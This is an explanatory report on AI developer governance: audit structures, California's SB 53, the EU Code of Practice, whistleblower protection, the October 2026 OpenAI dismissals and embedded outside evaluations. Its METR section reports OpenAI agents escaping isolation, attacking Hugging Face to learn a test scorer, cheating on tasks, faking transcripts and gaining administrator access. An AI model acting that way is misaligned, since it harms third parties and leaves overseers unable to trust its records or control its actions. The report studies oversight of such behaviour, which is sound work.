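- An independent board committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both kinds of auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

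This resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. The internal team looks like internal audit, but accounts of the accord don't show whether most of the profession's independence rules apply to it.

| Independence rule | Under the accord |
|---|---|
| The board approves the team's charter, plan and budget | Open |
| The board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal | Open |
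| The chief auditor reports to the board on substance | The board committee receives the team's reports |
| Auditors have unrestricted access to people and records | Open |
| The chief auditor meets directors without executives | Open |
| Auditors don't assess their own recent work | Open, and at risk if the team also fixes problems |

The last row depends on what the team does about a problem. Mascellino says the team checks whether the company has fixed identified problems, which is normal work for auditors. Business Standard says the team is expected to ensure that problems are addressed. If that means the team makes the repairs itself, it will later have to judge its own work.

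A developer could therefore satisfy the accord with a team whose budget, staff and access depend on the head of research. The accord would also allow a fully independent audit department. The team's independence depends largely on the board committee, which could demand the missing protections before it accepts the team's reports.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a fine. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

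### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its reporting duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| What the developer must report | Who receives it | When |
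|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | After a yearly review, and within 30 days of a material change |
| A report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
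| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public authority | Within 24 hours |

According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, California's law lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The duty to report on internal use also helps upward reporting, because somebody has to write an assessment before the company can send a summary.

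The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that takes over somebody's website without hurting anyone might not qualify.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent how they follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low standard, because it basically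 requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and communicate honestly about it.

Honest communication is harder to enforce when findings get lost inside the company. An executive who receives a softened summary can publish a false claim in good faith, and SB 53 makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law requires a developer to describe its internal governance but lets the company design it. Apart from protecting employees who report dangers, it does little to ensure that a finding reaches the board.

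The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further into how a company organises itself. Companies sign it voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight of risk management can go to a board committee.
- Ownership of the risks can go to executives such as the head of research.
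- Support and monitoring can go to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development.
- Assurance can go to a head of internal audit, who reports on whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Under the Code, a company that follows these arrangements is presumed to have met the commitment, but other designs can also be acceptable. The separation of monitoring from research is relevant to reorganisations like OpenAI's, where one vice president is responsible for both research and safety, although OpenAI may have given the Code's monitoring role to someone else. Under OpenAI's EU framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, while the US board committee is told about material changes to the framework. The Irish directors therefore also need the original findings.

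Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They commit to encouraging a healthy risk culture, for instance by rewarding caution and letting staff challenge decisions. The Code suggests anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Surveys can't reveal a missing transcript, but they can help auditors decide which teams to examine first, starting with those where nobody feels able to object.

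The Code sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident. If a researcher knows in June and an executive hears in August, they may disagree about when the company learned of it. To meet a two-day deadline, a company needs a rule that staff escalate incidents within hours.

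### Directors' duty to have a reporting system

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to oversee the company. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referrals. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important information to the board.

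Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, liability is hard to establish because only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the lack of good faith that a court requires. A board that received regular but softened reports would probably not be liable.

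*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more concrete. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that they had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to bring them safety problems. Managers had allegedly received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

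The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make an effort to monitor it directly. The court decided only that the case could proceed, and didn't rule on whether the allegations were true. The parties later settled.

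A frontier developer's shareholders could argue that model safety is just as central to its business. Under *Marchand*, a safety team and a published framework might not protect directors who had no way of hearing about dangerous test results. Directors would be in a much stronger position if they had a committee with regular safety reports and a rule for urgent findings. But the duty is to have a reporting system, and courts give directors wide freedom in designing it, so they could meet the duty with a route that delivers findings intact only 41% of the time.

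The possibility of a lawsuit may also lead executives to deliver bad news by telephone, because directors who ignore a warning in the board's papers may find it harder to claim good faith. The Blue Bell case is a reason to put warnings in writing, because the shareholder used the fact that the minutes didn't mention food safety as evidence that the directors had never discussed it.

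## What protects employees who go outside the normal reporting line?

Suppose the team lead in the pathogen case leaves the 12 transcripts out of the summary, and the researcher objects but gets no answer. She can still report the finding by a route that bypasses her manager. California law protects her on some of these routes, but on the others she may lose her job even if she is right about the risk. The table lists the routes in order of distance from her manager.

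| Route | What the employee risks | What the company can reasonably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | The company may work out who she is | Details of the pathogen, which she can refer to by file number |
| Internal audit or the board | Managers may resent that she went over their heads | Very little |
| Regulator | Her name may get out | Model weights, code and customer data that have no bearing on the danger |
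| Outside evaluator | Dismissal for breaking confidentiality | Model designs, and anything outside the evaluator's agreed task |
| Press | Dismissal, and a lawsuit for breach of contract | Nearly all unpublished technical details |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires every large frontier developer to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the text on FindLaw, the company must send the person who used it a monthly update on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director a report accuses. If the researcher uses the channel nine days before a release, the directors may not see the report until about 80 days after the release.

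Anonymity offers little protection when few people know the facts. Only the researcher and her team lead know about the 12 transcripts, so any message about them identifies her. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who sent a report. LawAI adds that staff may avoid a channel run by the company's own lawyers, because those lawyers owe their duty to the company.

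Internal audit can better conceal a source's identity. If the researcher tells an auditor which test to look at, the auditor can request all 400 transcripts as part of a routine audit, find the 12, and report them without mentioning her. Going to the board exposes an employee more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo about Chinese espionage reached some OpenAI directors in 2023, lost his job the following April. He claims that OpenAI used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The reason reported at the time was an alleged leak, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

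The researcher can go to California's attorney general without first trying the internal channel. But SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general's office to keep her name confidential, and LawAI doubted that the office had a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The office has since sued OpenAI under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

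An outside evaluator such as METR can often judge a technical finding better than a regulator, but SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people staff can safely report to. An employee who talks to one therefore depends on the company's permission. Even a company that welcomes evaluators may limit what its staff can tell them. Anthropic, for example, has given METR's staff wide access to its systems but excludes model designs because of the risk of leaks.

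SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Journalists can still help employees without that protection, as they did for OpenAI's staff in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

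That June, Kokotajlo also signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter against confidentiality agreements. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, partly addresses both complaints. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop staff from making the reports it protects, which can include reports of dangers that break no law. But it mainly protects reports to superiors and authorities, so it might not help someone today who wanted to be free to criticise their company in public, as Kokotajlo did with OpenAI.

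### Whom SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. This now includes reports that a developer has broken SB 53, for instance by not following its own safety framework.

SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court might read it more narrowly.

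The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
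- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a human directed.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a factor in the company's actions. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This helps employees, because the company holds most of the records. A court can also order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and when deciding, it must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other staff.

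LawAI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. Damages from a lawsuit could cost the company far more, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

The anonymous channel also has a lower threshold than the protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. If the company identifies and punishes her, she has a claim under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch might use the channel properly and still have no protection.

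### One researcher under three sets of rules

SB 53 almost certainly covers the researcher in the pathogen case because she tests models for biological misuse, but it might not cover an engineer who builds the chat window and happens to see the transcripts.

Suppose she tells the attorney general, nine days before the release, that in 12 of 400 attempts the model gave usable help with one step. A court would ask whether she had reasonable cause to believe that this was a specific and substantial danger on the scale SB 53 requires. The model helped with only one step toward a weapon, and SB 53 excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. The court might well agree with her, but she can't be sure it will when she decides whether to report. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

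Then the company releases the model and publicly reports that its tests found nothing of concern. That claim may break SB 53's rule against misleading statements, so she can now report a suspected breach of the law without arguing about how many people might die. The law thus protects her better after the release than before it, when her report could have done the most good.

California's rules would probably not protect a contractor. LawAI notes that frontier developers often rely on contractors for red teaming and safety tests, and that companies that test models for a developer aren't protected either. A court might treat a contractor as an employee if she had worked full-time for one company for years, but she would have to persuade the court of that before the rules protected her.

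The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects family members, which SB 53 doesn't, and LawAI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive can protect someone who goes public, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. To be protected, the researcher would have to argue that leaving out the transcripts broke one of the company's duties under the Act, such as the duty to assess systemic risks. She might find the directive hard to use if she worked in San Francisco for an American company.

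The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category fits the researcher's complaint well, even before the release, and doesn't require her to show that more than 50 people could be hurt.

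Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. Unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised more scrutiny of technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it is unclear whether they will pass this bill.

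### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

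The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

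Each of them reports a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

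On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms. They had also discussed their outside contacts with directors and top executives, they wrote, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly to outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

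OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring models and working with outside evaluators.

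OpenAI didn't say what information the three had mishandled or what the further breach of trust was. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

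Some circumstances support the researchers. Korbak and Balesni had spent months arguing inside OpenAI against model designs that would be harder to monitor, and Korbak believes the company fired him for this. But OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. If OpenAI wanted to punish people for speaking out, it could have done so earlier, though it may have become less tolerant as the attacks by its agents brought more scrutiny.

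On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by November 13.

A lawsuit could bring out more evidence, but one based on SB 53 would be difficult. The law doesn't protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt. It might protect concerns that the researchers raised with their superiors, if those concerns related to a specific and substantial danger. A warning that future designs could make models harder to monitor may be too general to qualify. If the researchers showed that their warnings were protected and had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

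### Why a dismissal silences other staff

The researchers' former colleagues can't see the evidence either, but they know that three people who criticised the company and talked to outsiders lost their jobs on the same day. Suppose an employee used to think that talking to an outside evaluator carried a 1% chance of dismissal, and now thinks the chance is 5%. If dismissal would cost her $1 million in pay and shares, the expected cost of one conversation has risen from $10,000 to $50,000, even if OpenAI had an excellent reason to fire the three.

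Uncertainty about the rules makes the effect worse. An employee who knows she may discuss test results but not model designs can still talk about test results, but if she doesn't know where the limit is, she will probably avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He has an interest in this being true, but it is also what one would expect.

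In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other staff notice this.

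A company may have good reasons not to explain why it fired people. Publishing the details could violate their privacy, weaken the company's position in court, or reveal the information it was trying to protect. Even thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, accepts that OpenAI might have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little.

Companies also have to enforce confidentiality. A leaked model design could help competitors, including less careful ones, and a leaked test result could help someone develop a pathogen. If a company never punished leaks by people who cited safety, anyone who passed on secrets could escape punishment by claiming to be a whistleblower. A company that can't trust its own staff with secrets will probably also show less to outside evaluators.

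Written rules would reduce the conflict. They could list the subjects staff may discuss with each organisation and the apps staff may use. When the company fires someone for breaking those rules, it could give that person the specific reason in writing, even if it tells the public nothing.

Someone independent, such as internal audit or a committee of directors, could check whether the company applies its rules fairly. Suppose 40 employees had used an unapproved app for work, and the company fired only the three who had criticised the company. Comparing the files would reveal this, without any of them being published. If the company had also fired people for the same offence who had no record of criticising it, the committee could tell staff so. Staff might not fully believe the committee, but they would have better evidence than a statement from the executives who made the decision.

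### What a rising number of reports can mean

A company that sets up a good reporting channel will probably receive more reports, and executives may mistake this for a decline in safety. Suppose that in one year 100 problems deserve a report and staff report 10 of them. The next year there are 80 such problems, but staff trust the channel more and report 40. Reports have quadrupled, even though there are fewer problems and the number left unreported has fallen from 90 to 40.

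More reports can also be a bad sign. The company may have more problems than before, or staff may be reporting trivial ones because they get a bonus for each. Directors can't tell which from the total alone.

Internal auditors can help by looking for problems independently. In the example, they might find 20 problems each year through random checks of test records, then look up how many staff had already reported. They would expect about two in the first year and ten in the second. This increase would be good evidence that staff had become more willing to report problems. If total reports rose but staff had still reported only two of the 20, the company would probably just have more problems.

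Directors can also look at who reports and how. If more people give their names, employees are probably less afraid of retaliation. If reports stop after a well-known dismissal, directors should not assume that the problems have stopped.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Both have campaigned for stronger protection, so they aren't neutral, but the claim is plausible. Executives have a good reason to respond to an employee's concern if they know the employee can otherwise safely take it to the attorney general.

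## What can outside evaluators check that internal audit cannot?

Outside evaluators can check the board and the internal audit team itself. A chief auditor reports to the board, so she is badly placed to say that it ignored her, and she can't give an independent opinion on her own team. Outside evaluators can also compare one developer's tests with another's and tell the public what they found.

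Outside evaluators see less of the company than internal auditors do and spend less time there, but their careers don't depend on it as the auditors' careers do. They still rely on the company for access and often for fees.

| Question | Better placed to answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff run every test the safety framework requires? | Internal audit | It can search the records at any time |
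| Does a fix still work six months later? | Internal audit | It is still there |
| Are the company's tests weaker than its competitors'? | Outside evaluator | It may have worked with several developers |
| Did the directors act on serious findings? | Outside evaluator | It doesn't answer to them |
| Did the internal auditors avoid the largest risks? | Outside evaluator | It didn't choose the audits |

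Outside evaluators that refuse fees still depend on companies for access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good relationships with companies affected its work. For example, METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

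*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. Under the existing rules, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

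For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, probably because they expected an honest report to reach the regulator.

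The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than a model's danger. Two technicians at the same chimney should get similar numbers, but biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer gives usable help with a pathogen.

A company's own audit team could still copy much of this. The chief auditor could assign auditors at random, so that no team lead gets a friendly one every year. The board could pay for audits from a separate budget and base part of the auditors' pay on how well their conclusions hold up. A second auditor or an outside specialist could repeat a random selection of the work. Suppose an auditor writes 50 conclusions in a year and softens five of them. A colleague who rechecks ten at random has about a 69% chance of catching at least one softened conclusion. But the company would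 still fund the audits and employ every auditor.

Outside evaluation of AI companies is currently more like auditing in Gujarat before the experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Developers could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the evaluators, but there are so few qualified organisations that a random draw would have little to choose from.

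### METR's six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders work in its offices: two METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could do there. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on site between July 29 and August 16.

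OpenAI gave the outside evaluators a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

From this material, METR established that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to cheat and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some also practised faking their own transcripts. METR found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. An auditor who uses a transcript as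 evidence therefore has to consider whether the model altered it.

The extra days gave METR much better evidence. On the first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. METR then checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in its data for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If METR had left after two days, it would have had to rely on the smaller set and on OpenAI's choice of what belonged in it.

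Nobody could read all this in six days, since a single transcript could be as long as a shelf of books. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph. Another described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems but didn't make clear that it was malicious. METR said it could not rule out that its agents had lied. An internal team with six months could have had people read far more of the transcripts.

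METR also had to limit itself to seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI, nearly all of them about what the agents did and why. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. It also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, since they had gained administrator access by July 19.

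METR's findings therefore concern the agents much more than the company. They don't show which managers heard the earlier warnings about monitoring, or what those managers told the board. An internal auditor with access to emails and board papers could investigate both.

OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. It also said that decisions about drafting and redactions had been influenced by its worry that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR stood by its conclusions, but an internal auditor who wants to stay on good terms with a manager faces a similar temptation.

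A commenter on the report's LessWrong page wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as the US investigators who study air crashes, and suggested that a law could require this after a serious enough incident. Such a body wouldn't need a company's invitation, and could ask questions the company would prefer to leave out.

### The four embedded assessments

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

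| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
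| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its evaluation into four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the model, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. The answer to the last question affects the others because if a model can undermine control without revealing this in its reasoning, finding no sign of it in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

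METR may also carry out a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI made the announcement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that the first assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

The terms also differ on publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If the worst behaviour appears in that model, directors should still learn of it, because the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release.

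OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its published evidence. But a company could still remove the three most convincing examples from a report, and readers who overlook the explanation might then think the conclusion is poorly supported.

### Talking to staff and proving what they say

Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee can't report a problem to an assessor confidentially if the assessor must first tell the company.

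Apollo may not be able to publish what it learns, even from an approved conversation. It first has to establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In the invented biology audit, the internal auditors could use the team's calendar to confirm what two testers had told them about a cancelled check. An assessor without access to such a calendar would have to ask OpenAI to confirm that one of its managers had cancelled a safety check. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm a claim, but might not learn what the claim was. The rule requiring confirmation has a purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge.

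OpenAI decides what else Apollo sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not to avoid embarrassment. An assessor will rarely be able to tell which motive was behind a refusal. An internal auditor could look at everything OpenAI withheld and check whether the stated reasons were true.

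### Conflicts of interest

Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part and may screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping out someone who also advises a competitor, but it could also use this power to reject a harsh critic. It would therefore be useful for Transluce to publish how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

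Transluce has already promised to list the access it requests and which requests OpenAI approves or declines. It can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to executives and then to the board committee.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Thezvi thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, but also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if Goodfire both helped OpenAI's researchers improve a training run and judged whether that run was safe, it would be assessing its own work.

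### The September pledge

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly say it falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

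thezvi makes a further objection, which matters more for internal audit. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They may reveal a great deal about its models and tests without showing whether an executive overruled a warning or skipped a required review.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also see the programme as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point.

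OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A short pilot is also a reasonable way to find security problems before giving outsiders wider access. That would explain a gradual start, but it doesn't explain why Altman had promised more two months earlier.

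The pilot's limits may affect its results. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If so, the most accurate report would say that Apollo couldn't tell whether the models were safe, and OpenAI should not present that as a clean result.

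### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Altman made his pledge after Anthropic had made the same one. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems. The terms of that access are closer to what both companies promised.

| | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models and records, within an agreed scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have |
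| Staff | Apollo may speak freely only with approved employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information |
| Kept back | Internal Slack, and material withheld for security, technical or property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Publication | OpenAI may redact non-public information | No veto, but redactions in narrowly defined categories |

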